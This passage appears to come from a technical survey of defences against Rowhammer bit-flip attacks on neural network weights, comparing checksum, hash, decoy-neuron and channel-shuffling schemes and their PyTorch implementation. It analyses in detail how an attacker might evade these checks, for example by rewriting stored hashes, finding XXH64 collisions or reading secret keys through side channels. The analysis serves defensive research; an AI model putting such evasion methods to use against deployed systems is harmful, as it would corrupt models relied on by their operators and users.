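In 1 gigabyte of memory with one weak cell in 100 million, an attacker has a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one exact bit and a chance of about 2 × 10^−113 for 28 exact bits. Each additional flip is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker with a fixed list of bits. DeepHammer avoids this problem by choosing from the bits that can be flipped in the memory. Abumandour and colleagues avoid it by accepting a flip anywhere in the small groups of high-precision numbers, and they calculate at least a 94.8% chance of getting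 one in the same memory. Binarised models also keep those numbers in high precision, because binarising them would greatly reduce accuracy.

Weight reconstruction, also from 2020, recomputes blocks of weights while the network runs, to dilute the error from a flipped weight. It failed against an adaptive attacker in the backdoor test described earlier. It also doesn't protect biases and normalisation parameters, on the assumption that they are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely. Abumandour and colleagues have since hit biases and normalisation weights on a real server.

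Javaheripi and Koushanfar object that all these methods only increase the number of flips an attack needs, without preventing or detecting it. An operator whose binarised network has suffered 300 flips gets no warning before the next 241. The criticism is fair, but a defence that makes an attack take twenty times as long may be worth having if something else on the machine can detect the hammering before the attack succeeds.

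A more practical objection is the time and computing power that retraining takes. Converting a finished model to 8-bit weights is easy, and Rakin and colleagues found that it loses negligible accuracy even without retraining. Going down to one bit requires training the network again. Hong and colleagues noted in 2019 that training a large model from scratch could take a week on a supercomputing cluster. Retraining also produces a different model, which the owner has to test before using.

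### The first checks at run time

Integrity checks need no retraining. Liu, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators*, described their method as the first real-time detector for attacks on quantised networks. It encodes only the weights the network is most sensitive to, and uses a trained classifier to try to distinguish attacks from harmless random errors, though the classifier can mistake either for the other. In a comparison by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, the detector caught 96% of attacks on ResNet-20 but also flagged 12% of undamaged models. An operator who had to reload a healthy model that often would probably switch the detector off.

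A checksum avoids false alarms because the same weights always give the same result. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed one around the flips that progressive bit search usually makes. Three of the five authors had invented that search. (*RADAR* is unrelated to the radio-based Rowhammer detector of the same name mentioned earlier.) They ran the search 100 times on each of two models, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 were in the top bit of a weight, as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of the affected weights were small, between −32 and 32, and the flips were scattered widely through the network. A check that concentrates on top bits can therefore be very small.

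RADAR works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the program sorts the weights of each layer into groups of a fixed size, from 8 weights to several hundred. It takes the members of a group from places far apart in the layer, which is called interleaving.
2. It adds up the weights in each group. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines which weights it adds and which it subtracts. This is called masking.
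3. From the sum M it keeps two bits as the group's signature: S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It stores these in memory on the processor chip.
4. Each time the network runs, the program recomputes the signatures from the weights as they arrive from DRAM, and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If a group doesn't match, the program sets every weight in it to zero and carries on.

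Flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by exactly 128, up or down. An odd number of these flips always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so S_A and S_B both stay the same. The table shows this for a group of four weights.

| Case | Weights in memory | Sum | Signature (S_A, S_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
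| Plain sum, no flips | 3, −5, 12, 20 | 30 | 0, 0 |
| Plain sum, one flip | −125, −5, 12, 20 | −98 | 1, 1 |
| Plain sum, two opposite flips | −125, 123, 12, 20 | 30 | 0, 0 |
| Second weight subtracted, no flips | 3, −5, 12, 20 | 40 | 0, 0 |
| Second weight subtracted, two opposite flips | −125, 123, 12, 20 | −216 | 1, 0 |

In the third row, two small weights have become very large, but the plain sum is still 30. Masking catches the pair in the last row because the key happens to treat the two weights differently. If it treated them alike, these opposite flips would cancel again. When it treats them differently, two flips in the same direction cancel instead. A random key therefore gives an even chance of detecting two top-bit flips in one group. The masked checksum still misses some pairs of flips, but the attacker can't know which ones.

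Interleaving makes such pairs rarer. If a layer has eight groups, the first might contain weights 0, 8, 16, 24 and so on. Flips that are close together in the layer then usually fall in different groups, where each is alone and changes S_B. In ResNet-20 with groups of 64 weights, RADAR detected about seven flips out of ten without interleaving and more with it. In ResNet-18 with interleaving, it detected about 9.5 out of ten, even with large groups. An attack escapes entirely only if it goes undetected in every group it changes. Li and colleagues simulated ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights, and all ten went undetected about once in 100,000 trials with groups of 32 and about once in a million with groups of 16.

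RADAR also tests an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the interleaving, and who adds ten flips chosen to cancel the first ten in the checksum. Detection stayed near its usual level with interleaving but collapsed without it. An attacker can also avoid the top bits and flip the next bit down, but then needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and a third signature bit catches those. Neither test resembles ROBBIN, which uses whatever flips are possible in the memory, at any position in a weight. A two-bit signature can easily miss flips in the lower bits, so RADAR's detection rates may not hold against such an attack.

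### What zeroing a group recovers

Setting hundreds of weights to zero does less harm than keeping one that has jumped from 3 to −125, because most weights are already close to zero. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.18%. Zeroing the affected groups brought it back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy of more than 69%, which is higher than any figure in its results table. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 18.0% and recovered to 81.1% with groups of 8 and 61.3% with groups of 32.

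Smaller groups recover more accuracy but need more signatures. Li and colleagues chose groups of 512 for ResNet-18, whose signatures take 5.6 kilobytes, and groups of 8 for ResNet-20, whose signatures take 8.2 kilobytes. In a simulation of a small eight-core Arm processor, the check with interleaving added 1.8% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3% to that of ResNet-20. CRC, a standard error-detecting code, would have added about five times as much in each case.

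Zeroing keeps a service running, but it leaves ResNet-18 up to nine percentage points less accurate, and further flips would cause more groups of weights to be zeroed. It makes sense as a stopgap until the program can load a clean copy. Li and colleagues mention reloading as the alternative but avoid it because of the delay.

### Hashing only the sensitive layers

HASHTAG, the check by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, replaces the sum with a hash and covers only part of the network. To choose the layers, it estimates how much the error L would change if a parameter p switched sign. By a first-order approximation, the change is about 2p × ∂L/∂p, so the parameter's sensitivity is proportional to

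(p × ∂L/∂p)².

A layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities, because progressive bit search rarely hit the same layer more than about five times. Computing the scores requires no retraining, only one backward pass through the network and some data, which in the tests was 20 training images per class.

For each chosen layer, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit Pearson hash. This uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The program goes through the weights x_1, x_2 and so on in a secret order and updates a running value h:

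h_i = T(h_(i−1) XOR x_i),

where XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The last value is the signature. If the hash differs at run time, the program raises an alarm and the user reloads the model.

The bound on detection follows from the table T, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. If only one weight changes, the running value changes at that point and stays different to the end, so the change is always caught, however many of the weight's bits flipped. If two or more weights change, a later change might restore the correct running value. Only one of the 256 possible values would do this, so the chance of a miss is about 1/256, or 0.4%. If the attacker changes several weights in each of k hashed layers, the chance that all of the changes escape detection is (1/256)^k. RADAR's chance of missing a pair of top-bit flips in one group is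 one half.

In 50 simulated attacks on each of six image classifiers, HASHTAG caught every attack after hashing one layer of VGG11 or AlexNet, two of ResNet-20 or ResNet-18, and three of ResNet-34. MobileNetV2 has 53 layers and needed five of them, since three caught only 96.2% of attacks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared their results with the best published figures for the other two checks:

| Check | Network | Detected | False alarms | Storage | Added time |
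|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encoding | ResNet-20 | 96% of attacks | 12% | 47 KB | Not given |
| RADAR | ResNet-20 | 97.5% of flips | 0 | 8.2 KB | 5.27% |
| HASHTAG, 2 layers | ResNet-20 | 100% of attacks | 0 | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| HASHTAG, 8 layers | ResNet-20 | 100% of flips | 0 | 2.1 KB | 0.03% |
| RADAR | ResNet-18 | 96.2% of flips | 0 | 5.6 KB | 1.83% |
| HASHTAG, 7 layers | ResNet-18 | 100% of flips | 0 | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |
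| Weight encoding | ResNet-34 | 100% of attacks | 4% | 302 KB | Not given |
| HASHTAG, 3 layers | ResNet-34 | 100% of attacks | 0 | 0.8 KB | Under 0.01% |

The comparison of times favours HASHTAG. RADAR checks every layer, and its figures come from a different, simulated processor. HASHTAG's percentages are relative to the network's running time on the main processor of an embedded board, where ResNet-18 took almost 21 seconds per run. On the same board's graphics processor, the network took 0.2 seconds and hashing two layers took 0.7 milliseconds, which is still a small overhead of about 0.35%.

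A more serious doubt is that HASHTAG's mathematical bound covers only the layers it hashes, which are chosen according to where one particular attack usually strikes. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers are checked, but they tested the check with the standard search, which does not try to avoid those layers. An experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that an attacker could avoid them. They assumed that software protected all the bits their search had picked in VGG-16, ran the search again on the remaining bits, and repeated this for ten rounds, and the attack hardly weakened. The attack on robot-control networks mentioned earlier also moved to another layer when the first was protected.

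Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack would get past both checks, because it targets biases and normalisation weights, whereas RADAR guards the top bits of 8-bit weights and HASHTAG picks the layers that a gradient-based search would attack. They did not run the attack against either. If they are right, a simple remedy would probably be to hash every layer, including its high-precision numbers. The signature and its table take 257 bytes per layer, so all 21 layers of ResNet-18 would need about 5.4 kilobytes, roughly as much as RADAR. Nobody would have to guess which layers matter, and the user would need no data. The added time would grow with the number of weights, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar do not report it for a whole network.

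### Where the signatures are kept

Both checks assume that the attacker cannot change the signatures. Li and colleagues store them, along with the secret key and the interleaving distance, in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor chip that Rowhammer does not affect. This is reasonable on a small embedded processor whose SRAM a program can address directly. On an ordinary server, though, the on-chip memory is mostly cache, and the hardware decides what stays in it. Yao and colleagues point out that some Intel processors let an administrator reserve part of the cache for one application, which might keep the signatures there. Without such a feature, the signatures end up in the same DRAM as the weights. RADAR is then a software-only defence, but its main assumption no longer holds.

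Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that their signatures would be safe even in DRAM, because they occupy less than 5 kilobytes and so would be hard to hit. That looks optimistic today. Five kilobytes span two pages, and if those pages fall at random on the modules that Roy and colleagues tested, the chance that at least one page has a weak cell ranges from 14% on the best module to 85% on the worst. Abumandour and colleagues physically flipped bits in a network's biases even though the targets covered only nine pages.

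A stray bit flip in a stored signature only causes a false alarm, after which RADAR zeroes a healthy group of weights and HASHTAG prompts an unnecessary reload. To hide a damaged weight, the attacker must instead change the stored signature to match the new one. With RADAR, a single top-bit flip in a weight changes S_B and, about half the time, S_A as well, so one or two more flips in exactly the right places would hide the damage. With HASHTAG, the new hash differs from the old one in about four bits on average, all in the same byte, and the attacker cannot calculate the new hash without the secret order.

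RADAR's key and interleaving distance must also stay secret, not just intact. Abumandour and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used Rowhammer as a side channel to read part of a model's weights. If an attacker could read the key and interleaving distance in the same way, masking would no longer help, and every group would have an equivalent of the pair of opposite flips in the third row of the first table.

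## Hash checks as a PyTorch extension, 2021

ModelShield, published in 2021 by Guo and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and the carmaker NIO, hashes every layer in full, whereas RADAR keeps only two bits for each group of weights and HASHTAG hashes only a few layers. ModelShield keeps nothing secret, doesn't change the model or need training data, and runs on the same GPU as the network. Of the designs from this period, it comes closest to meeting the six requirements, but it may not withstand an adaptive attacker.

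Before deployment, a program computes a hash of each layer's weights and stores the hashes next to the weights. When a request arrives, the network runs as usual. The program then hashes every layer again and compares the results with the stored values. It releases the answer if they all match. Otherwise, it reloads clean weights and the network runs again.

### Why the check comes after the network

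*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a PyTorch extension that hashes a model on an Intel GPU when it loads and stops with an error if the result is wrong. This catches a tampered file, but not a Rowhammer attack, which changes the model in memory after loading. Checking only at loading leaves the longest gap between checking the weights and using them. Regular checks shorten that gap but don't close it, and Li and colleagues point out that an attack at run time can get around them.

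ModelShield hashes a layer after the network has used it, and this order handles most bit flips. If a bit flips before the network reaches the layer, the answer may be wrong, but the flipped bit is still in memory for the check to detect. If it flips between use and hashing, the answer is unaffected, but the program rejects it needlessly. If it flips after the hash, the answer is also unaffected, and the check on the next request finds the damage. A wrong answer gets past the check only if the attacker restores the bit after the network has used the layer and before the program hashes it.

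Guo and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that a memory cell can flip in only one direction. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports that fewer than 7% of positions flip both ways when both neighbouring rows are active. But when the researchers hammered one neighbour at a time, the direction of the flip depended on which one they hammered. In the module they show in detail, every position that flipped from 0 to 1 when they hammered one neighbour flipped from 1 to 0 when they hammered the other. An attacker who can choose which neighbour to hammer might therefore be able to undo a flip.

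A better argument for ModelShield is that the attacker has little time. In the paper's tests, a network took 17 to 21 milliseconds to process an image, so an attacker would have at most that long to restore a bit, and far less for a bit in one of the last layers. Even 17 milliseconds could be long enough, since it allows about 300,000 activations at the rate of the 2014 test rig. But the attacker would also have to know when the network had finished with the layer, and the one-sided tests in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* hammered for a full 64 milliseconds. On a shared GPU, the attacker may get no chance at all. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes a setting in which customers take turns on the GPU, by default for 250 milliseconds each, so the network and the check would usually both finish within one turn.

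### Doing without a secret key

A keyed hash depends on a secret number as well as the data, but anyone who has the data can compute an unkeyed hash. An attacker who damages a layer can therefore compute the damaged layer's unkeyed hash, and the check would pass if that value replaced the stored one. Guo and colleagues considered a keyed hash but concluded that the key would have to stay on the processor chip, which would require new hardware. They chose an unkeyed hash and argued that Rowhammer is too imprecise to write a chosen value over the stored one.

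Li and colleagues keep RADAR's secret key in memory that the chip already has, so the claim that a key needs new hardware is too strong. Even a key in ordinary DRAM would help, because under the usual threat model the attacker cannot read the victim's memory directly, and flipping a bit in the key would change the hashes and raise an alarm. A key in DRAM is still less secure than one on the chip, since the attacker might learn it through the side channel that threatens RADAR's secrets.

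### Making the hash fast enough

Li and colleagues dismissed standard checks such as MD5 and CRC as too slow. Guo and colleagues also found SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash, too slow. It processes data in blocks, and each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a GPU can hash several layers at once but cannot spread a single layer over its thousands of threads. Checking VGG-11 with SHA-256 took almost eight times as long as running the network.

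They made two changes. They replaced SHA-256 with xxHash, a much faster hash that is not designed to withstand attackers, and they arranged the work in a two-level hash tree. The program divides a layer of n blocks into c chunks, and a separate GPU thread hashes each chunk. It then joins the c results together and hashes them once more. If each step takes time t, the total is

L = (n/c − 1)t + (c − 1)t = (n/c + c − 2)t.

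More chunks shorten the first stage and lengthen the second. The derivative of the total with respect to c is (1 − n/c²)t, which is zero at c = √n, where the total is (2√n − 2)t. A layer of 10,000 blocks therefore needs the fewest steps with 100 chunks. Each stage then takes 99 steps, so the total is 198, compared with 9,999 without the tree.

The formula assumes that each chunk's hash fills a whole block. ModelShield uses XXH64, the 64-bit version of xxHash. *xxHash fast digest algorithm* (Collet and Josefsson, 2025) specifies that XXH64 takes in 32 bytes per step and produces an 8-byte hash. Four chunk hashes therefore fit into one block, and the second stage needs only about c/4 − 1 steps. The best number of chunks is then 2√n, and the 10,000 blocks would take 98 steps.

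Guo and colleagues measured the times on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti with one input image. The percentages below give each check's time relative to the network's own running time.

| Network | Weights in largest layer | Running the network | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 36,864 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms (168%) | 0.92 ms (5.4%) | 0.02 ms (0.1%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280,000 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms (381%) | 12.52 ms (64%) | 0.19 ms (1.0%) |
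| VGG-11 | 2,359,296 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms (781%) | 22.12 ms (105%) | 0.37 ms (1.8%) |

The paper reports a 0.10% overhead for MobileNetV2 with the tree, but 0.19 milliseconds is about 1% of 19.51 milliseconds. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, and the main claim of an overhead below 2% still holds.

That claim depends on how fast the network runs. VGG-11's largest layer has 64 times as many weights as ResNet-20's, yet VGG-11 took only 23% longer to run, so fixed costs probably account for most of the running time of these small models. Software that cuts those costs would make the same check a larger share of the total. If VGG-11 ran in 5 milliseconds, for example, the check would add 7%. But the time for the check depends only on the weights, so a server that processes 32 images together needs one check for all of them.

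The paper does not report results for SHA-256 with the tree, which would have been the more cautious combination. The tree made xxHash 46 to 66 times faster. If it did the same for SHA-256, the overhead would be about 4% for ResNet-20, 6% for MobileNetV2 and 13% for VGG-11. Some operators would accept those overheads, although 13% is more than Yan and colleagues consider practical.

### Could an attacker rewrite the stored hash?

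Guo and colleagues base their case on two properties of a good hash. Changing one input bit changes many hash bits, and the hash looks random, with about as many ones as zeros. To make the stored hash match damaged weights, an attacker would have to flip many of its bits, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. Because a hash fits within one row and the researchers assume that all cells in a row flip in the same direction, they conclude that an attacker could almost never write the right value.

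The size of this protection is easy to calculate. Suppose the cells can flip only from 1 to 0. For each bit of the hash, the old and new values form one of four equally likely pairs, and only the change from 0 to 1 is impossible. For a 64-bit hash, the chance that the new value is within reach is therefore

(3/4)^64 ≈ 1 × 10^−8,

or about 1 in 100 million. When it is within reach, a third of the bits have to change on average, so the attacker needs about 21 exact flips.

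For SHA-256, the same calculation gives (3/4)^256, or about 1/2^106. Guo and colleagues give 1/2^127 without a derivation. Their figure fits a hash with exactly 128 ones and 128 zeros. The chance that 128 bits all keep their old value is 1/2^128, and allowing either flip direction doubles it. The average over all hashes is higher because some have far more of one bit value than the other. Both probabilities are negligible. The paper gives no figure for the 64-bit hash it recommends, for which the probability is much higher.

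An attacker who knows the weights can also compute the hash of any damaged layer in advance. The 1 in 100 million chance then applies to each set of weight changes the attacker considers, and there are many possible sets. xxHash's official site gives a speed of 19.4 gigabytes per second for XXH64 on one processor core. At that speed, hashing 100 million versions of ResNet-20's largest layer takes just over three minutes.

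The assumption about direction is also unsound. The DDR4 tests by Luo and colleagues contradict it, and Lin and colleagues found flips in both directions in one bank of a GPU's memory. *RowPress* (2023) describes a related fault, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time. This fault usually flips bits in the opposite direction to Rowhammer, and mostly in different cells. An attacker who can flip bits in both directions could in principle reach any hash value.

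The number of exact bit flips an attacker needs protects ModelShield better than the direction of those flips does. Even if bits can flip in both directions, the attacker must change 32 bits on average to turn the old 64-bit hash into the new one. An attacker could search for damage that needs fewer changes, but only about one set of weight changes in 26 billion gives a hash that differs in seven places or fewer. The cells holding those bits would also all have to be weak. In the worst module from 2014, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable, and if such cells were scattered at random, the chance that seven given cells were all weak would be about 2 × 10^−23. Weak cells can cluster, as in the 8-byte DDR4 words with up to seven flips mentioned earlier, but the attacker needs specific bits to flip and the rest of the word to stay unchanged. Guo and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable, though later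 measurements contradict the premise they based it on.

### Could damaged weights keep the same hash?

An attacker could evade the check without changing the stored hash if the damaged weights produced the same hash, which is called a collision. Cryptographic hashes make collisions extremely hard to find. Guo and colleagues argue that ModelShield does not need this property because Rowhammer gives an attacker so little control.

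xxHash certainly doesn't have the property. hiqbn (2019), in *Any known xxhash collision so far?*, asked for an example on the project's page, and xxHash's author replied that users must assume anyone can produce collisions on demand and that 64 bits are too few for any protection. xxHash's site warns against using it wherever an attacker chooses the input and profits from a collision. In the same discussion, another contributor posted a program that takes random data, adds fixed numbers to two 8-byte blocks, and gets the same XXH64 hash as before. The program also picks the seed at random. A seed is an optional starting value for the hash, and this result means that a secret seed would not turn XXH64 into a safe keyed hash.

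That collision is of little use for Rowhammer. Adding a large fixed number to a block changes about half of its bits, so an attacker would have to flip more than 40 specific bits across the two blocks. But much smaller collisions must exist. VGG-11's largest layer has 18.9 million bits, which form about 10^21 sets of three. A 64-bit hash has 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so if XXH64 behaves like a random function, there are about 60 sets in which flipping all three bits leaves the hash unchanged.

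An attacker could use one of these sets only if they found it, all three bits were in cells that flip in the required direction, and the flips harmed the network. If the attacker could flip only one memory bit in 10,000, about 1,900 of the layer's bits would be available, and the attacker would have to consider combinations of about seven before expecting even one collision. Finding it would mean searching some 10^19 combinations, although the simple structure of XXH64 might shorten the search. Guo and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. Their argument makes it look difficult but does not establish the strict prevention that the paper claims.

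A wider cryptographic hash or a keyed hash would remove the doubt but would be slower. In xxHash's single-core benchmark, SipHash, a keyed hash, runs at 3.0 gigabytes per second and Blake2, a cryptographic hash, at 1.1. A hash's width matters as much as its type. *Crossfire* (2025), a later defence for networks that process graphs, uses Blake2b but keeps only 4 bytes per layer. A random change to a layer has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving those 4 bytes unchanged, so an attacker who can compute the hash could find a collision by trying a few billion sets of changes, however strong the hash function is.

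### What the tests covered

Guo and colleagues simulated the attack by running the public code for progressive bit search, which changed the weights in software, on 8-bit versions of the three networks. With no defence, 50 bit flips were enough to reduce all three to random guessing. With ModelShield, accuracy did not fall, because the program found the changes and restored the weights. Nearly any hash would pass this test, since the simulated attacker never changed a stored hash, looked for a collision or tried to flip a bit back before it was checked.

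The comparison with binarisation-aware training is less reliable. According to the paper's background section, it takes at least 500 top-bit flips to defeat a ResNet-20 trained this way, but in the paper's results, the accuracy of the same kind of model begins to fall very fast after about 20. A model that declines that quickly should not need 500 flips to reach random guessing. The higher figure agrees with the 541 flips that Abumandour and colleagues cite, so the paper's own test may have understated how well retraining works. ModelShield's overhead and detection results don't depend on this comparison.

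ModelShield hashed weights in GPU memory, which nobody was known to have attacked with Rowhammer in 2021. Lin and colleagues published the first attack on a separate graphics card in 2025, and *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) reports 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks.

The paper doesn't report how long a reload takes, and an attacker who can keep flipping bits could force repeated reloads. It also doesn't specify where the clean copy is stored. A copy in main memory would also be exposed to Rowhammer, so the program should hash the reloaded weights too.

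Guo and colleagues discuss only weights, but Abumandour and colleagues did the most damage by flipping bits in biases and normalisation values. PyTorch stores some of a network's numbers as parameters, which training adjusts directly, and others as buffers, such as the running averages used in normalisation. A complete check has to hash both, along with the scale factors of quantised weights. Hashing the data does not protect the program that runs the network or performs the check. *BitShield*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, deals with bit-flip attacks on networks compiled into standalone programs.

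### Running the check in current PyTorch

ModelShield consists of a CUDA kernel (a function that runs on an NVIDIA GPU) and a script that lets PyTorch programs call it in one line. This fitted PyTorch well in 2021 because programs normally ran a network one operation at a time, so a check written on the line after the network call also ran after the network.

PyTorch 2.0 introduced a compiler, torch.compile, in 2023. It records a network's operations as a graph and optimises the graph as a whole. A hash check can still work with torch.compile, but the programmer has to decide whether to put the check inside or outside the compiled graph. PyTorch (2026) announced the current version, 2.14, on 2 September.

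A programmer can attach a check with a module hook, a function that PyTorch calls automatically before or after a chosen part of the network runs. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026) explains that the compiler supports hooks if the programmer installs them before compiling and does not change them afterwards. By default, PyTorch does not detect later changes to a compiled model's hooks, so a check added after compiling might never run, without raising an error. A setting makes PyTorch detect such changes, but reduces speed somewhat.

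Constable warns that hooks on individual layers can also slow a model down significantly. For some common modules, including convolutions, a hook forces the compiler to split the graph and run that module outside it. A single hook on the whole network avoids many of these splits, and it suits ModelShield, which needs only one check at the end.

The hash kernel also needs preparation, because the compiler traces Python code and generally cannot trace into a CUDA function. *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a forum discussion about running C code from hooks, suggests either switching off compilation for the hook or registering the function as a custom operator, which avoids splitting the graph. According to PyTorch's *Custom Operators* (2025), the compiler does not trace into such an operator and runs it unchanged.

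According to PyTorch's *Custom Python Operators* (2026), the programmer must supply a fixed description of the operator's inputs and outputs, including which inputs it modifies. If the operator returns data, it also needs a "fake kernel", which gives the output's shape and type without reading any real values. The opcheck function tests whether the description is correct. For programs that run without Python, the programmer defines the operator in C++ instead. None of this needs new hardware or a modified copy of PyTorch, but it takes more than one line of code.

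Placing the operator inside the graph creates a subtler problem, because compilers assume that data in memory change only when the program changes them, and Rowhammer violates that assumption. If the program never uses the result of the hash, the compiler may remove the operation. *Functionalization in PyTorch* describes a compiler step that deletes unused operations. The programmer can prevent this by making the released answer depend on the result, or by registering the operator as having an effect beyond its output. PyTorch's *torch.fx.node.has_side_effect* recommends registration for new operators. The name of the function used to register them begins with an underscore, which by convention marks it as internal and liable to change.

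The compiler may also change the order of operations. zou3519 explains in *A new strategy for automatic custom operators functionalization* that PyTorch converts programs into a form that makes operations easier to reorder and merge. A hash and a network layer both only read the weights, so the compiler can treat their order as irrelevant. If the hash moved ahead of the layer, the program would check the weights before using them, which would reopen the gap ModelShield was designed to close.

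Keeping the check outside the graph is safer, because the compiler cannot remove or move it. The compiled network produces its output, then the next line of ordinary Python starts the hash kernel and waits for the result. The program releases the answer only after that. This is essentially the 2021 arrangement, and it adds a short wait at the end of each request.

A reload also has to work with the compiled model. The simplest method is to copy clean values into the existing tensors (PyTorch's arrays of numbers), but this puts the weights back in the same weak memory cells. If a custom operator does the copying, the programmer has to list every tensor it overwrites. According to PyTorch's *torch.library* (2022), the behaviour is undefined if this list is wrong.

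PyTorch now has a built-in function, *torch.hash_tensor*, that returns a 64-bit hash of a tensor, but its only method is to XOR all the elements together. Two flips in the same bit position therefore cancel, whatever their direction. For example, the weights 3 and 12 give 15. If the top bit of each flips, they become −125 and −116, which also give 15. Progressive bit search nearly always picks top bits, so this function would miss any layer in which the attack had flipped an even number of them. An operator who wants a check like ModelShield's still has to supply the hash kernel.

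## Decoys, shuffled weights and a defence inside memory, 2022 to 2026

Although Guo and colleagues had hashed every layer of a network in under half a millisecond, several later designs tried to avoid checking all the weights. Some lure the attacker into flipping bits that are easy to check, and others try to make the flips land where they do little harm. Both approaches depend on guessing how the attacker chooses bits. Most published attacks on quantised weights had chosen bits with a gradient search, but Abumandour and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can do without one.

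### Decoy neurons

HASHTAG hashes the layers where a gradient search is most likely to flip bits. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) doubted that a defender can predict those layers. They ran progressive bit search on ResNet-20 three times with different images, and no single layer received a flip in every run. So they created their own weak points in the network and checked only those.

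The search favours weights with large gradients. If a weight w carries the output o of one neuron to neuron j in the next layer, its gradient is

∂L/∂w = o × δ_j,

where δ_j is the sensitivity of the error L to neuron j's input. Enlarging a neuron's output therefore enlarges the gradients of all its outgoing weights. Liu and colleagues call a neuron treated this way a honey neuron. The quickest method multiplies the neuron's output by a factor γ and divides its outgoing weights by γ, so the product stays the same. If a flip then changes the stored weight by Δw, the next layer receives

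(w/γ + Δw) × γo = wo + γ × Δw × o.

Suppose o is 1, w is 12 and γ is 3. The decoy stores a weight of 4 and sends an output of 3, so their product is still 12. Flipping the weight's top bit now changes the product by 384 instead of 128, which makes this bit an attractive target.

This method needs no retraining, but rounding the smaller weights to integers slightly reduces accuracy. Another method fine-tunes the network for a few epochs (passes through the training data). In tests, Liu and colleagues put 2 to 25 randomly chosen decoys in each of ten layers, or in each of AlexNet's eight layers. While the network runs, the program adds up the decoys' weights in small groups and compares the sums with stored values. If a sum is wrong, the program restores that group from a clean copy, which Liu and colleagues suggest keeping in a trusted execution environment.

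They simulated 50 attacks of each type on five image classifiers and a speech recogniser, and the check detected every one. Repair worked less reliably, because some flips missed the decoys. Accuracy returned to within three percentage points of the original after 90% of attacks with progressive bit search and 85% of attacks with DeepHammer's search. The version without retraining lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, took 1.1% to 9.7% more time and used at most 1.3% more storage.

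It is doubtful that checking a few weights is faster than hashing all of them efficiently. The decoy check added 0.11 milliseconds to ResNet-20 and 0.34 to MobileNetV2, whereas Guo and colleagues had hashed all the weights of these networks in 0.02 and 0.19 milliseconds on an older graphics card. The comparison is rough because the software also differed.

Decoys also make a network easier to break. DeepHammer's search needed an average of 16 flips to ruin the original ResNet-20 and only five to ruin the version with decoys. If the check misses those flips, the operator is worse off than with no defence.

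Liu and colleagues tested attackers who know how the defence works but not where the decoys are. For example, some avoided the weights with the largest gradients or the neurons that trial attacks hit repeatedly. The check still detected every attack, and the average repair rate was between 75% and 82%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the decoys' locations can bypass them completely, but they consider such an attacker often impractical.

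That may be too optimistic, since the attacker in their threat model already has the weights of the altered network. If the operator started from a public model and used the method without retraining, the attacker could compare the two versions and look for weights that had shrunk by a factor of γ. Liu and colleagues propose adding more decoys and making other sensitive neurons less sensitive. With these changes, the fully informed attacker needed between 82 and 243 flips on ResNet-20, up from 14, but those flips would no longer hit the decoys and so would not set off the check.

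### Shuffled channels

*HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, changes the positions of the weights in memory but keeps their values. Each layer of an image classifier produces several channels, and each channel has its own weights. The program can reorder a layer's channels without affecting the result, as long as it reorders the next layer's weights and any normalisation values to match. An attacker who has chosen a bit at a particular address will then hit a different weight.

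In a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels, shuffling the channels gives each weight 256 possible positions, so about one shuffle in 256 leaves a particular weight where the attacker expects it. This is much more likely than guessing the order of all the channels, since n channels have n! possible orders, a huge number even for n = 16. Shuffling also moves whole weights, so a flip aimed at a top bit still hits the top bit of some weight in the layer, which is more harmful than flipping a bit at random.

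Gongye and colleagues found that a shuffled network usually kept most of its accuracy but occasionally lost a lot. They therefore added a monitor that stores 20 reference images and the network's correct output scores for them. After each batch of requests, the program runs one of these images through the network and measures how far the scores have changed. If the average change over all 20 images exceeds a threshold, the program reloads the model from disk.

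The design works with finished PyTorch models and needs no retraining. Its designers recommend shuffling every second, because an attacker needs tens of seconds to prepare a precise bit flip. They tested ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-18 with 20 simulated attacks and 4,000 shuffles each. With a low reload threshold, all three networks kept almost all their accuracy. Shuffling and monitoring reduced throughput by 0.8% to 1.4%, and frequent reloads during an attack reduced it further. The throughput loss stayed below 10% for ResNet-18 and was larger for the two smaller networks, which take longer to reload relative to their running time.

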